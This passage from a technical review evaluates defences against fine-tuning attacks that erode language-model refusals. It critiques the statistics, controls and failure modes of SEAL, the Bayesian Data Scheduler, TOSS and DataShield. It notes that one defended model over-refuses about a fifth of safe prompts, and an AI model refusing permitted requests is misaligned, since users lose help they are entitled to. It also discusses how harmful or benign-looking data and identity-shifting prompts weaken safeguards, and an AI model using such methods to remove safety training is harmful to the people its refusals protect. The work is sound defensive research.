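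Shen and colleagues do not state how many HH and SlimOrca prompts they used. Every win rate they report for Merlinite on these prompts is a multiple of 1/640, which suggests 640 prompts, or 320 if ties count as half a win. With either number, the standard error of each win rate would be about 2 to 3 percentage points.

Differences between training runs add to this. A random 80% of RedOrca contains about the same proportion of red-teaming data as the whole, so training on it should produce a similar model after slightly fewer steps. But the models trained on it scored differently. On HH, Merlinite scored 10 points above parity and Llama-3 less than 1 point above. On SlimOrca, Merlinite scored 5 points above parity and Pythia almost 9 below. The tables have one figure per method and no error ranges, so it is unclear how much of this variation would remain if the runs were repeated.

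Shen and colleagues suggest that the comparison methods did badly on Pythia's task because a weaker model's performance drops more when a filter removes good examples by mistake. That can't explain why adding safety examples, which removes nothing, scored 5.5 points below parity on SlimOrca.

The SEAL paper also argues that more capable models learn better selectors, because SEAL gained more on Llama-3 and Merlinite than on Pythia. But the ranking used to select Merlinite's data came from Phi-3-mini, which has only a billion more parameters than Pythia-2.8B. When Pythia's ranking selected the data for Merlinite, the average gain over random selection was still about 7 points, compared with 5 when Pythia was trained on the selected data. Some of the difference must therefore come from the model being fine-tuned rather than the quality of the selector.

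### Reading a win rate on harmful prompts

A win rate on HEx-PHI is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the judge has to prefer one answer even when both are refusals. In an example from Shen and colleagues, the prompt asks how to hack into a company's database, steal confidential information and distribute it. The reference model declines but adds that many online tutorials teach hacking step by step. The other model only declines, and the judge rightly prefers it. But neither model gave instructions, so a count of fulfilled requests might show no difference between them.

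The same win rate can therefore result from different changes in safety. Suppose the reference model fulfils 40 of 100 harmful requests and the new model fulfils only 2 of those 40. If the new model wins the 38 cases in which only it refused and half of the other 62, its win rate is 69. If both models instead refuse all 100 requests and GPT-4 prefers the new model's wording in 69 cases, the win rate is also 69, although the new model is no less likely to comply.

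SEAL's win rate of 69.29 on Llama-3 is compatible with either case. If style made no difference, this rate would mean SEAL prevented the model from fulfilling roughly 38% of the requests. Publishing the number of requests each model fulfilled would have shown which case was true and taken little extra work, because the answers already existed.

Some evidence suggests that the reference models had lost safety. Shen and colleagues found that the safety-trained Pythia model's win rates on HH and HEx-PHI fell after standard fine-tuning. For Merlinite, SEAL's average on the two tests stayed close to that of the model before fine-tuning, while standard fine-tuning scored well below it. These comparisons also use win rates, so they show that the judged quality of the answers declined, but not how many requests the models fulfilled.

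On Anthropic HH, SEAL's 16.7-point gain over random selection for Merlinite could also partly reflect more useful answers to ordinary questions.

### SEAL on benign data

In their benign-data test, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 90% of the OpenOrca examples, with Alpaca-cleaned as the safety set.

| Method | Average gain over parity | HEx-PHI | Anthropic HH | SlimOrca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
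| SEAL | 1.48 | 52.58 | 52.03 | 49.84 |
| Random 90% | 0.80 | 53.48 | 50.16 | 48.75 |
| DSIR | −0.17 | 51.38 | 48.59 | 49.53 |

SEAL's average gain was 1.48 points, only 0.68 points more than random selection's, and random selection did better on HEx-PHI. All these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Shen and colleagues attribute SEAL's slight loss on SlimOrca to having fewer training examples, but if the test had 640 prompts, SEAL's win rate of 49.84% is only one prompt short of half.

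This test matters to developers whose data contains nothing plainly harmful, because benign data can still weaken refusals, as Qi and colleagues found with Alpaca. The results provide no real evidence that SEAL prevents this. A safety set made up of refusals might have worked better.

### Harmful scores for the Bayesian Data Scheduler

In their main experiment, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the sentiment task SST2 using 1,000 fine-tuning examples, with another 1,000 safety examples available. They replaced up to 20% of the fine-tuning examples with harmful ones. The middle columns show the harmful score at each harmful ratio.

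| Method | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | Average | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.30 | 21.90 | 33.70 | 49.30 | 61.70 | 33.58 | 90.39% |
| RepNoise | 1.20 | 20.70 | 32.10 | 45.60 | 55.50 | 31.02 | 92.38% |
| Vaccine | 1.30 | 12.10 | 28.30 | 44.10 | 55.20 | 28.20 | 92.91% |
| Lisa | 0.90 | 14.50 | 23.70 | 31.20 | 39.10 | 21.88 | 91.13% |
| Booster | 1.90 | 4.80 | 8.30 | 14.20 | 25.50 | 10.94 | 93.03% |
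| Bayesian Data Scheduler | 1.10 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.30 | 1.34 | 93.83% |

The plain model was trained first on the safety data and then on the fine-tuning data. Like Booster, RepNoise and Vaccine are meant to prepare the model before fine-tuning. RepNoise removes information about harmful content from the model's internal representations, and Vaccine trains the model to tolerate disturbances to those representations. Lisa alternates between safety data and fine-tuning data but does not weight the examples.

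As the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data rose, the Bayesian Data Scheduler's rate of unsafe answers stayed near 1%, while every other method's rate increased. When 20% of the data was harmful, the Bayesian Data Scheduler produced about 13 unsafe answers per 1,000, compared with 255 for Booster and 617 for plain fine-tuning. These differences are far too large to be due to chance.

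When the fine-tuning set contained only SST2 examples (first column), plain fine-tuning gave a harmful score of 1.30, so there was almost no damage to prevent. The experiment therefore tests protection against harmful examples mixed into the data, but not against benign examples that erode refusals.

Most of the difference in accuracy also comes from the clean dataset, where plain fine-tuning reached 81.54% and the Bayesian Data Scheduler 93.81%. Hu and colleagues think that first training the model heavily on refusals made it less able to learn a new task, and that harmful examples partly undid this. Across the four mixtures that contained harmful data, plain fine-tuning averaged 92.60% and the Bayesian Data Scheduler 93.84%, a difference of about 11 of the 872 test sentences.

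They then raised the harmful ratio much further.

| Harmful ratio | Harmful score, Booster | Harmful score, Bayesian Data Scheduler | Accuracy, Bayesian Data Scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40.60 | 1.20 | 93.32% |
| 0.4 | 68.40 | 1.50 | 93.19% |
| 0.5 | 77.20 | 1.20 | 93.00% |
| 0.6 | 76.90 | 1.50 | 92.66% |
| 0.7 | 77.50 | 1.50 | 92.29% |
| 0.8 | 76.30 | 1.60 | 92.78% |
| 0.9 | 75.90 | 1.50 | 92.89% |
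| 1.0 | 76.60 | 1.80 | – |

At a ratio of 0.9, only 100 SST2 examples remained, but accuracy was less than a point lower than with 1,000. A model can learn SST2 from very little data because the sentences are short and there are only two labels, so even guessing would be right about half the time. A method could wrongly give almost no weight to most of the benign examples and hardly lose any accuracy, so high accuracy on SST2 is weak evidence that the weights preserve useful data.

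The last row is not directly comparable with the others because the Bayesian Data Scheduler used the larger set of 5,000 safety examples in that test. The row has no task accuracy because no task data was left to learn from.

### Other tasks, models and attacks

Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with other tasks and models at a harmful ratio of 0.1. GSM8K consists of grade-school maths problems. AlpacaEval consists of open-ended instructions, and ChatGPT judged how helpful the answers were. The first three rows use Llama-2-7B, and the last two use SST2. Each cell gives the harmful score, then the task score.

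| Task or model | Plain fine-tuning | Booster | Bayesian Data Scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNEWS | 30.70 / 85.90 | 7.10 / 87.20 | 1.10 / 89.10 |
| GSM8K | 14.80 / 15.20 | 6.40 / 17.10 | 2.00 / 18.30 |
| AlpacaEval | 40.70 / 45.67 | 36.70 / 45.19 | 2.30 / 48.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 64.30 / 94.50 | 11.20 / 93.69 | 1.30 / 94.50 |
| Qwen2-7B | 25.50 / 94.84 | 1.60 / 95.64 | 0.90 / 94.72 |

AlpacaEval is the most informative of these tests because its benign examples are written answers to varied requests, so they look more like the harmful ones. The harmful score rose only to 2.30. The task result is less certain because the test had 104 prompts, so the 2.4-point difference from plain fine-tuning amounts to two or three answers. On GSM8K, the method solved 31 more of the 1,000 problems than plain fine-tuning, but still got more than four-fifths of them wrong.

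The advantage over other defences depends on the model. On Qwen2-7B, Booster produced only seven more unsafe answers per 1,000 and was almost one percentage point more accurate.

Two further tasks, ViGGO and CACAPO, required the model to turn structured data into text. With 30% harmful data, the Bayesian Data Scheduler had harmful scores of 1.30 on ViGGO and 1.40 on CACAPO, compared with 45.80 and 52.60 for Booster. Its answers also shared more words with the reference texts than Booster's did, scoring 0.88 against 0.84 on ViGGO and 0.70 against 0.63 on CACAPO.

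Hu and colleagues also took harmful examples from other datasets while keeping BeaverTails as the source of the safety data. With attack data from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings likely to lead to toxic continuations, the harmful score was 1.50 at a ratio of 0.1 and 1.90 at 0.3. With AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, the scores were 0.80 and 0.90. Booster's scores ranged from 18.20 to 28.40. The weights thus seem to work even when the harmful examples and the safety set come from different sources.

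In another test, every fine-tuning example began with an identity-shifting prompt of the kind Qi and colleagues had used. The harmful score stayed between 1.50 and 1.70 at harmful ratios from 0.1 to 0.8. This does not show that the method would catch the original attack, because the test data also included ordinary harmful examples for the selector to find, whereas the original attack worked with ten conversations that contained nothing toxic.

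### What the low scores mean

A harmful score has an advantage over a win rate because it measures how often a model gives unsafe answers without comparing it to another model. A fall from 33.70 to 1.20 means about 325 fewer unsafe answers in 1,000. Errors by the moderation model could change either score somewhat, but they are very unlikely to explain a difference that large.

Small differences between low scores are unreliable, so most of the Bayesian Data Scheduler's scores, from 0.80 to 2.30, are hard to tell apart. At a score of 1.2, the standard error is about 0.3 points, and a moderation model that wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers would give a perfectly safe model a score of 1.

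A model can also improve its score by refusing too often, and the Bayesian Data Scheduler's model refused about a fifth of the safe prompts in XSTest. Accuracy on SST2 and AGNEWS would not reveal this problem, because requests to classify film reviews or news items rarely resemble dangerous ones.

The evidence is strong for cases where a provider has refusals similar to those it wants to preserve and someone uploads a small dataset containing openly harmful examples. It is much weaker for datasets in which each example looks harmless on its own.

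### Losses for offline bilevel selection

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on RedOrca and used either BlueOrca or the reward-model version of Anthropic HH as the trusted set. The table shows losses averaged over four runs, so lower is better for the trusted sets. The last two rows include new answers the model wrote to 10% of the questions.

| Method | BlueOrca | RedOrca, with BlueOrca | Anthropic HH | RedOrca, with HH |
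|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedOrca only | 0.94 | 1.27 | 0.71 | 2.07 |
| Random selection | 0.92 | 1.25 | 0.74 | 1.63 |
| LESS | 0.92 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 1.75 |
| DSIR | 0.91 | 1.24 | 0.82 | 1.67 |
| Equal mixture | 0.88 | 1.31 | 0.58 | 1.77 |
| Offline bilevel selection | 0.85 | 1.25 | 0.53 | 1.72 |
| New answers, fixed questions | 0.83 | 1.20 | 0.47 | 1.45 |
| New answers, lowest-weighted questions | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.43 | 1.37 |

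The equal mixture is the fairest comparison for offline bilevel selection, because both methods train the model directly on the trusted set. On BlueOrca, mixing lowered the loss by 0.06 compared with training on RedOrca alone, and bilevel selection lowered it by another 0.03. This further gain was larger than the reported spread across runs, which was 0.010 for mixing and 0.006 for bilevel selection.

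The gain is also small. The losses are probably averages per token, because the sum over a whole answer would be much larger. If so, losses of 0.88, 0.85 and 0.82 correspond to typical probabilities of 41%, 43% and 44% for each correct token. The model became slightly better at predicting good answers to ordinary requests, which is weak evidence that it refuses harmful requests more often.

The mixture weighted the two losses equally, and giving the trusted set a larger share might have matched bilevel selection on BlueOrca. In the published update, the softmax makes each fine-tuning example's weight very small, so the bilevel model may also have trained mostly on the trusted set. Comparing several mixing ratios would show how much of the 0.03 difference comes from choosing better examples.

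The RedOrca losses are even harder to interpret because some of the answers in that dataset are unsafe, and a lower loss on an unsafe answer means the model is more likely to give it. Offline bilevel selection also did no better than random selection on this measure. The two had equal losses with BlueOrca, and bilevel selection had the higher loss with Anthropic HH (1.72 compared with 1.63).

The large drop in loss from 1.25 to 1.02 may come from changing the answers. Xiao and colleagues say they measured this loss on the "selected" RedOrca data, and they take the drop as a sign of better data quality. If the measurement includes the new answers, some of the drop is automatic, because a model assigns high probability to text it generated. For example, if the lowest-weighted 10% of answers had an average loss of 2.8 and the new answers to the same questions have a loss of 0.5, the average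 over the whole dataset falls by 0.23, the full reported drop, even if the loss on every other example stays the same.

In their safety experiments, Xiao and colleagues reported these losses and the accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks, which improved with both offline selection and new answers. They did not test the safety of generated answers, so their safety results show only that the outer objective improved. The same models could have answered the prompts in HEx-PHI, and a moderation model could have checked the answers. In a separate experiment on data quality, GPT-4 Turbo judged generated answers, and the version with new answers had the highest win rate.

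### Safety and task results side by side

The table compares each method with a simple alternative from the same study, with the method's result first in each cell. Higher win rates and accuracies are better, as are lower harmful scores. The RedOrca loss is the closest thing to a task measure for offline bilevel selection, despite the problems described above.

| Method and setting | Simple alternative | Safety measure | Task measure |
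|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Random 80% | HEx-PHI win rate: 69.29 vs 56.31 | SlimOrca win rate: 53.88 vs 50.80 |
| SEAL, Merlinite-7B | Random 80% | HEx-PHI win rate: 61.50 vs 49.97 | SlimOrca win rate: 55.78 vs 55.00 |
| SEAL, Pythia-2.8B | Random 80% | HEx-PHI win rate: 54.51 vs 55.51 | SlimOrca win rate: 49.53 vs 41.25 |
| SEAL, benign data | Random 90% | HEx-PHI win rate: 52.58 vs 53.48 | SlimOrca win rate: 49.84 vs 48.75 |
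| Bayesian Data Scheduler, SST2, ratios 0 to 0.2 | Plain fine-tuning | Harmful score: 1.34 vs 33.58 | Accuracy: 93.83% vs 90.39% |
| Bayesian Data Scheduler, GSM8K, ratio 0.1 | Plain fine-tuning | Harmful score: 2.00 vs 14.80 | Accuracy: 18.30% vs 15.20% |
| Offline bilevel selection, BlueOrca | Equal mixture | BlueOrca loss: 0.85 vs 0.88 | RedOrca loss: 1.25 vs 1.31 |
| Offline bilevel selection with new answers, BlueOrca | Equal mixture | BlueOrca loss: 0.82 vs 0.88 | RedOrca loss: 1.02 vs 1.31 |

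No row shows safety improving at the expense of the task, but the experiments were not well suited to finding such a trade-off. SEAL's safety set and its task test both came from SlimOrca, so data that suited one also suited the other. SST2 needs so little data that losing benign examples barely matters. A harder test would use a specialized task whose useful examples resemble harmful ones, such as answering questions about drug interactions or computer security. A selector trained to preserve refusals might well give those examples too little weight.

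The results also do not show which method is safest. A win rate of 69.29 cannot be converted into a harmful score without knowing how many requests the reference model fulfilled, and neither figure can be derived from a loss. The experiments also differ in their data and training. Shen and colleagues had 22,000 potentially unsafe examples and used 112,000 ordinary instructions as the safety set. In their standard setup, Hu and colleagues had 100 harmful examples and 1,000 refusals, and they trained their final model directly on those refusals. A fair ranking would require running the methods on the same model and data, with the same safety examples and judge.

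The models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024, and the largest has 9 billion parameters. Newer models may have had more thorough safety training, which could leave less damage for a selector to prevent. They may also have been trained on public datasets such as BeaverTails, which would make those datasets less reliable as tests. A developer with a newer model can first fine-tune it without weighting and count its unsafe answers before and after. The weights are worth using only if ordinary fine-tuning makes that model noticeably less safe.

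## Controls, outside comparisons and failures

SEAL trains a model on fewer examples than ordinary fine-tuning does, and the Bayesian Data Scheduler adds refusals to the customer's data. Either change could make a model safer even if the learned weights had no effect. To show that the weights help, a study needs a comparison model trained without them, on the same amount of data for SEAL or with the same refusals for the Bayesian Data Scheduler.

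### Random subsets of the same size

Shen and colleagues ran this control on Merlinite-7B. In the table below, the safety gain is the average number of points above parity on Anthropic HH and HEx-PHI, and the task gain is the same measure on SlimOrca. The hours include selector training.

| Share kept | How the examples were chosen | Safety gain | Task gain | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | At random | 5.0 | 5.0 | 13 |
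| 80% | Ranking from Pythia-2.8B | 15.7 | 4.8 | 27 |
| 80% | Ranking from Phi-3-mini | 19.1 | 5.8 | 33 |
| 20% | At random | 15.2 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 20% | Ranking from Pythia-2.8B | 14.5 | 4.7 | 17 |
| 20% | Ranking from Phi-3-mini | 14.2 | 3.3 | 23 |

When Shen and colleagues kept 80% of the data, the rankings beat random selection on safety by 10.7 and 14.1 points. All three subsets were the same size, so dataset size can't explain the difference. This is the best evidence that SEAL's ranking improves safety.

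When only 20% of the data is kept, SEAL's safety advantage over random selection disappears. The random subset still contained about 4,400 red-teaming exchanges among its 22,400 examples, but the model trained on it for only about 1,050 steps, compared with 5,250 for the full dataset. Such a short run probably changes the model little, so SEAL's ranking has little damage to prevent. The result shows that SEAL's selection made no measurable difference to safety in a run this short, but not that SEAL fails to find harmful examples.

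It makes sense to try training on less data before using SEAL. Training on a random 20% of the data took three hours, while the best SEAL run took 33. The SEAL run scored 2.9 points higher on the task and was 3.9 points safer, but the safety gap is within about two standard errors.

There is no control run that trains on the full dataset for 1,050 steps. Such a run would separate the effect of shorter training from the effect of seeing fewer distinct harmful examples.

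### Mixing in safety data without weights

Hu and colleagues tested how much the weights contribute in one experiment, on SST2 with 30% harmful data. Mixing the safety set and the fine-tuning set without weights gave a harmful score of 11.20 and an accuracy of 93.69%. Adding the weights lowered the harmful score to 1.20 and the accuracy to 93.32%.

With the weights, the model gave about 100 fewer unsafe answers per 1,000, a difference far larger than chance could explain, and misclassified about three more of the 872 test sentences. Booster, the strongest rival defence in the main comparison, scored 40.60 at the same harmful ratio. Unweighted mixing, which means training on both datasets at once, accounts for 29.4 of the 39.4 points between Booster and the Bayesian Data Scheduler, and the weights account for the other 10. Hu and colleagues left unweighted mixing out of their main comparison,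 where it would probably have come second at the higher harmful ratios.

The 11.20 figure is also hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. With Gaussian priors, which probably kept the softmax weights nearly equal, the harmful score was 20 to 22 even though only 10% of the data was harmful. Unweighted mixing did better with three times as much harmful data. The obvious difference is scale, since nearly equal softmax weights are about 1/1,000 each, while an unweighted example presumably counts as 1. But smaller weights on the fine-tuning data should make the model safer, so either the code rescales the weights or the two experiments differ in some other way.

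Two further runs would show what the weights contribute. In one, the program would hold every softmax weight at 1/1,000. In the other, it would shuffle the learned weights among the examples, which keeps their distribution but breaks the link between each example and its weight. If the shuffled weights worked as well as the originals, the defence would not depend on identifying harmful data.

Hu and colleagues also compared their method with two filters that delete suspect examples. One uses a language model to check whether each example is harmful to use for fine-tuning. The other, SAFT, looks for unusual patterns in the model's internal activations.

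| Method | Harmful score, 10% harmful | Harmful score, 30% harmful | Accuracy, 10% harmful | Accuracy, 30% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 35.20 | 40.50 | 90.03% | 89.68% |
| SAFT | 27.60 | 29.60 | 91.28% | 90.89% |
| Bayesian Data Scheduler | 1.20 | 1.20 | 93.69% | 93.32% |

The judge is suspiciously weak. With 10% harmful data, filtering seems to have achieved nothing, since plain fine-tuning scored 33.70. With 30%, the judge's score of 40.50 falls between the scores for plain fine-tuning with 10% and 15% harmful data, which suggests it removed roughly two-thirds of the harmful examples. A judge that assesses each example separately should catch about the same share at both levels. GPT-4 caught all 100 of Qi and colleagues' openly harmful examples in 2023, so a better judge would probably have closed much of the gap.

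### SEAL re-tested on its own data

Two groups have re-tested SEAL while proposing their own methods. Both benefit if SEAL does badly, so their comparisons need the same scrutiny as the original results.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, drop individual tokens instead of whole examples. Their method, TOSS, fine-tunes one copy of the model on harmful examples and another on good task data. It scores each token in the fine-tuning set by its loss under the task copy minus its loss under the harmful copy. If the task copy gives a token a probability of 0.05 and the harmful copy gives it 0.6, the score is 3.00 − 0.51, or 2.49. TOSS ranks all tokens in the dataset together and excludes the highest-scoring 10% from the training loss. A variant, TOSS-Pro, adds the examples with the highest-scoring tokens to the harmful copy's training data and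 repeats the process.

The experiments used RedOrca, with BlueOrca as SEAL's safety set. GPT-4o was the judge, and the win rates are again measured against standard fine-tuning.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: HH | HEx-PHI | SlimOrca | Llama-2-7B: HH | HEx-PHI | SlimOrca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens dropped | 52.50 | 65.03 | 47.97 | 48.00 | 49.16 | 52.74 |
| All data plus safety examples | 51.49 | 64.63 | 50.47 | 48.16 | 51.34 | 53.10 |
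| DSIR | 67.38 | 60.83 | 53.81 | 63.70 | 56.99 | 52.03 |
| SEAL | 58.20 | 68.83 | 57.41 | 58.57 | 50.33 | 52.51 |
| TOSS | 88.82 | 87.54 | 68.37 | 83.22 | 69.90 | 57.29 |
| TOSS-Pro | 88.85 | 93.79 | 68.85 | 86.98 | 74.43 | 60.73 |

In the re-test, SEAL's three win rates on Llama-3 were within four points of those in the original paper, but the random control changed much more. On HEx-PHI, random selection was 13 points behind SEAL in the original, while dropping random tokens was only 3.8 points behind in the re-test. A 3.8-point gap on this test could be chance. The original control drops examples and the re-test control drops tokens, but neither selectively removes harmful data.

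The random control's win rate of 65.03 also shows a weakness of the measure. Dropping a random tenth of the tokens should barely change a model, so its win rate should be close to 50. If the single reference model happened to be less safe than usual, every other model would have an advantage over it, and a win rate of 60 on HEx-PHI might mean no improvement. Comparing each method with the random control is therefore more reliable than comparing it with 50.

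On Llama-2, SEAL was 1.2 points ahead of the random control on HEx-PHI and 10.6 points ahead on HH. DSIR beat SEAL on both safety tests for that model.

TOSS's large lead over SEAL is partly due to the set-up. Li and colleagues had every method discard 10%, whereas Shen and colleagues discarded 20%. About 20% of RedOrca comes from red-teaming data, so discarding 10% of examples would leave 10,800 of the 22,000 red-teaming exchanges even if the ranking were perfect. Discarding 10% of tokens is less restrictive if red-teaming answers are shorter than SlimOrca's, because a tenth of all tokens could then cover most of the harmful text.

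TOSS also used information that was not available to SEAL. Its harmful copy was trained on about 10% of Anthropic's red-teaming data, the same source as RedOrca's harmful examples, and its task copy on about 3% of OpenOrca, from which SlimOrca derives. A provider facing an unknown customer would not have samples of the attack.

To test whether selecting individual tokens helps, Li and colleagues averaged the scores within each example and dropped whole examples instead. This version did much worse. But if it also dropped only 10% of the examples, it had the same ceiling as SEAL, so the test can't separate the benefit of finer selection from the effect of the 10% cut-off.

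In the transfer tests, SEAL did worse than keeping all the data and adding safety examples. Li and colleagues trained two other models on the data selected for Llama-3-8B. On HEx-PHI, SEAL scored 51.39 with Llama-3.2-3B and 60.39 with Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 59.34 and 65.68 for the method that kept all the data. Based on tests with Merlinite-7B, Shen and colleagues had argued that SEAL's selections suit any model.

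### SEAL re-tested on benign data

In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied datasets with no openly harmful examples. They took 10,000 examples each from Alpaca and from Dolly, another public instruction dataset. For each method, they removed the 20% of examples it ranked as riskiest and fine-tuned three models on the rest, using rank-8 LoRA for three epochs with a learning rate of 0.0001. A moderation model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, then judged the models' answers to harmful requests from three benchmarks.

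DataShield starts from 100 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a compliant answer. It averages the model's internal activations over each kind of answer and subtracts one average from the other to get a "compliance direction". An example scores highly if its answer lies further along this direction than the model's own answer would. To save time, DataShield estimates the model's own answer from the activation at the last token of the prompt.

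Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate, in percent, on DirectHarm4, HarmBench and HEx-PHI. Layer-aware representation filtering (LARF), a 2025 method, also ranks examples by the model's internal activations.

| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | No filter | SEAL | LARF | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | 12.75 / 3.50 / 5.86 | 23.75 / 21.50 / 14.83 | 16.25 / 9.50 / 10.00 | 15.00 / 7.50 / 8.62 | 14.25 / 5.50 / 6.21 |
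| Llama-3-8B, Dolly | 12.75 / 3.50 / 5.86 | 79.00 / 77.50 / 70.69 | 66.75 / 65.50 / 48.27 | 62.50 / 61.00 / 44.80 | 60.00 / 56.50 / 40.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 11.00 / 9.50 / 7.93 | 61.75 / 47.50 / 34.48 | 42.50 / 21.50 / 16.55 | 39.50 / 18.00 / 14.14 | 32.50 / 14.50 / 10.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 11.00 / 9.50 / 7.93 | 80.50 / 80.00 / 59.66 | 53.75 / 55.00 / 29.65 | 50.25 / 52.00 / 26.89 | 47.00 / 37.50 / 17.93 |
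| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 9.50 / 6.50 / 10.69 | 61.75 / 51.50 / 51.38 | 43.75 / 28.00 / 20.68 | 34.75 / 18.50 / 14.83 | 26.75 / 12.50 / 11.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly | 9.50 / 6.50 / 10.69 | 78.50 / 83.50 / 76.21 | 55.25 / 56.20 / 48.27 | 52.25 / 54.00 / 43.10 | 51.25 / 48.00 / 37.59 |

Taken at face value, these figures are more favorable to SEAL on benign data than Shen and colleagues' own test, where it did no better than random selection on HEx-PHI. Here SEAL lowered the attack success rate in every setting, by 7.5 to 26.75 points on DirectHarm4. LARF did better than SEAL in every setting, and DataShield did best. But after training on Dolly, all three models still fulfilled about half or more of the DirectHarm4 requests in nearly every case, compared with roughly a tenth before fine-tuning.

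Duplicated results give good reasons to distrust the figures. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues trained models on the 1,000 examples that each method ranked as riskiest, and on the 1,000 that it ranked as safest. For SEAL, the two sets of results are identical to two decimal places in 16 of 18 cases. Training on opposite ends of a ranking should not produce exactly the same number of unsafe answers, so the SEAL runs or the tables probably contain an error. In the main comparison, the unfiltered results for Qwen2.5 on Dolly are identical to those for a gradient-based filter on Llama-3, so one of them is probably a copying mistake.

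It is also unclear how Zhang and colleagues ran SEAL. They do not give its safety set, penalty strength or number of epochs, and they do not mention tuning it for the new data. They describe the version that uses a reference copy, but Shen and colleagues leave that copy out by default. Their SEAL run took 40 hours to rank 10,000 examples on two L40 chips, compared with half an hour on one chip for DataShield and ten minutes for LARF. Shen and colleagues ranked 112,000 examples with SEAL in 14 to 20 hours, although they used smaller models and four chips.

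The main comparison also lacks a random 80% subset, and the separate test shows why it needs one. Llama-3.1 had an attack success rate of 21.50% on DirectHarm4 after training on 1,000 random Dolly examples, compared with 47.00% after training on 8,000 examples filtered by DataShield. The small random set also did better with Llama-3.1 on Alpaca and with the other two models on Dolly, but much worse with Llama-3 on Alpaca (36.75% compared with 14.25%). The amount of training can therefore matter more than the filter. Zhang and colleagues did not measure task performance, so it is unknown how much using less data, or filtering it, would reduce that performance.

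DataShield's best evidence comes from comparing the two ends of its own ranking. Llama-3's attack success rate on DirectHarm4 was 91.00% after training on the 1,000 riskiest Dolly examples, 37.00% after a random 1,000 and 2.00% after the 1,000 safest. This contradicts Guo and colleagues, who found that benign examples weakened refusals about equally wherever they fell in a gradient ranking. If DataShield's result holds up, some benign examples do much more damage than others, and weighting them makes sense. Part of the effect may come from answer length, though, because a model trained on one-line answers may reply too briefly to be harmful. The riskiest examples had much longer answers and included many open-ended questions and brainstorming requests, while the safest were mostly classification tasks and questions about a supplied passage.

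The gradient-based filters did less well. GradSafe compares each example's gradient with those of unsafe prompts, after replacing the answer with the word "Sure". Bi-Anchoring compares each example's gradient with those from one safe set and one harmful set, using only the first ten tokens of the answer. On Alpaca with Llama-3.1, GradSafe lowered the DirectHarm4 rate from 61.75% to 58.25%, and Bi-Anchoring lowered it to 52.00%.

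### How the weights go wrong

The experiments and the published examples point to four kinds of failure. Each leaves signs that a developer can look for.

**Hard benign examples rank low.** The update without a reference copy lowers the weight of any example with a high loss, including a harmless one that is hard to predict. The harmless sentence about the European University Association, near the bottom of SEAL's Llama-3 ranking, may be an example. Its answer mostly repeats words from the prompt, which should make it easy to predict, but a short answer can still have a high average loss if the model gives one token a low probability. In a 12-token answer, a first token with a probability of 0.01 adds 0.38 to the average. The low rank could also be due to chance, since each example's selector value gets only about three updates.

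The Merlinite run, which used Phi-3-mini's ranking, put a very similar example at the top. It turns a list of features of a coffee shop called The Cricketers into a sentence. The other example also turns data into a sentence, but it was at the bottom of its ranking. The three bottom-ranked examples in the Merlinite run all look like red-teaming exchanges. In one, the user asks why Canadians are so much nicer than Americans. In another, the user asks for a profane statement, and the assistant replies, "did you mean profane?"

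Across both runs, four of the six bottom-ranked examples appear to come from the red-teaming data, which makes up only a fifth of RedOrca. The rankings seem to place that data low, but none of the four answers gives usable instructions for causing harm. SEAL may be ranking examples low for a rambling conversational style as much as for danger. Shen and colleagues knew the source of every example, so they could have counted how many of the 22,400 discarded examples came from the red-teaming data. With an unlabelled dataset, the warning signs are harmless examples at the bottom of the ranking and a strong correlation between an example's rank and its loss under the original model.

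**Harmful examples can have a low average loss.** Li and colleagues compared a fine-tuned model's predictions, token by token, with those of a safe model and a deliberately harmful one. The shift towards the harmful model was largest in the first few tokens of an answer, where agreement replaces refusal. Averaging over the whole answer can hide this. For example, if a safety-trained model has a loss of 5 on each of the first five tokens of a harmful answer and 0.8 on each of the next 95, the average is 1.01. A benign answer with a loss of 1.1 on every token would get a lower weight than the harmful one, although it does not weaken refusals.

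A developer can check for this by scoring the first few tokens separately and reading the examples where the two scores differ most. Ignoring those tokens is a poor fix. When Li and colleagues excluded the first five tokens of every answer from training, the model became safer but did worse on SlimOrca. They also found shifts towards the harmful model later in the answers.

**Benign-looking data weakens refusals.** A fluent, helpful answer usually has a low loss under a safety-trained model, so a loss-based selector will tend to keep it. DataShield's riskiest examples include a long personal reflection on parenting. Zhang and colleagues found that after benign fine-tuning, the model's internal activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones but moved further along the compliance direction. If this shift causes the damage, fine-tuning makes the model more likely to comply without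 reducing its ability to distinguish harmful requests. Each example can look harmless on its own, so reading the lowest-ranked ones will not reveal the problem. Fine-tuning on the apparently benign examples alone and counting unsafe answers before and after tests for it.

**The safety set doesn't match the harm.** Hu and colleagues' tests of DSIR give an extreme case. When they used refusals of harmful prompts as the target data, DSIR's harmful score on SST2 was 56.10, far worse than the 33.70 for plain fine-tuning with 10% harmful data. They blame the difference between the safety set and the fine-tuning set. DSIR favours examples that share words with the safety set, and harmful prompts share more words with harmful examples than with film reviews, so DSIR probably selected the attack data. Shen and colleagues used DSIR with SlimOrca as the target and did not have this problem.

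SEAL and the Bayesian Data Scheduler use the model's loss, so shared words affect them less, but a mismatch can still distort their data weights. A sign of this is that the safety loss falls during training while the rate of unsafe answers stays the same. Breaking down the unsafe answers by type of harm will often show that they are concentrated in categories missing from the safety set.

### Does harmful data keep a higher loss?

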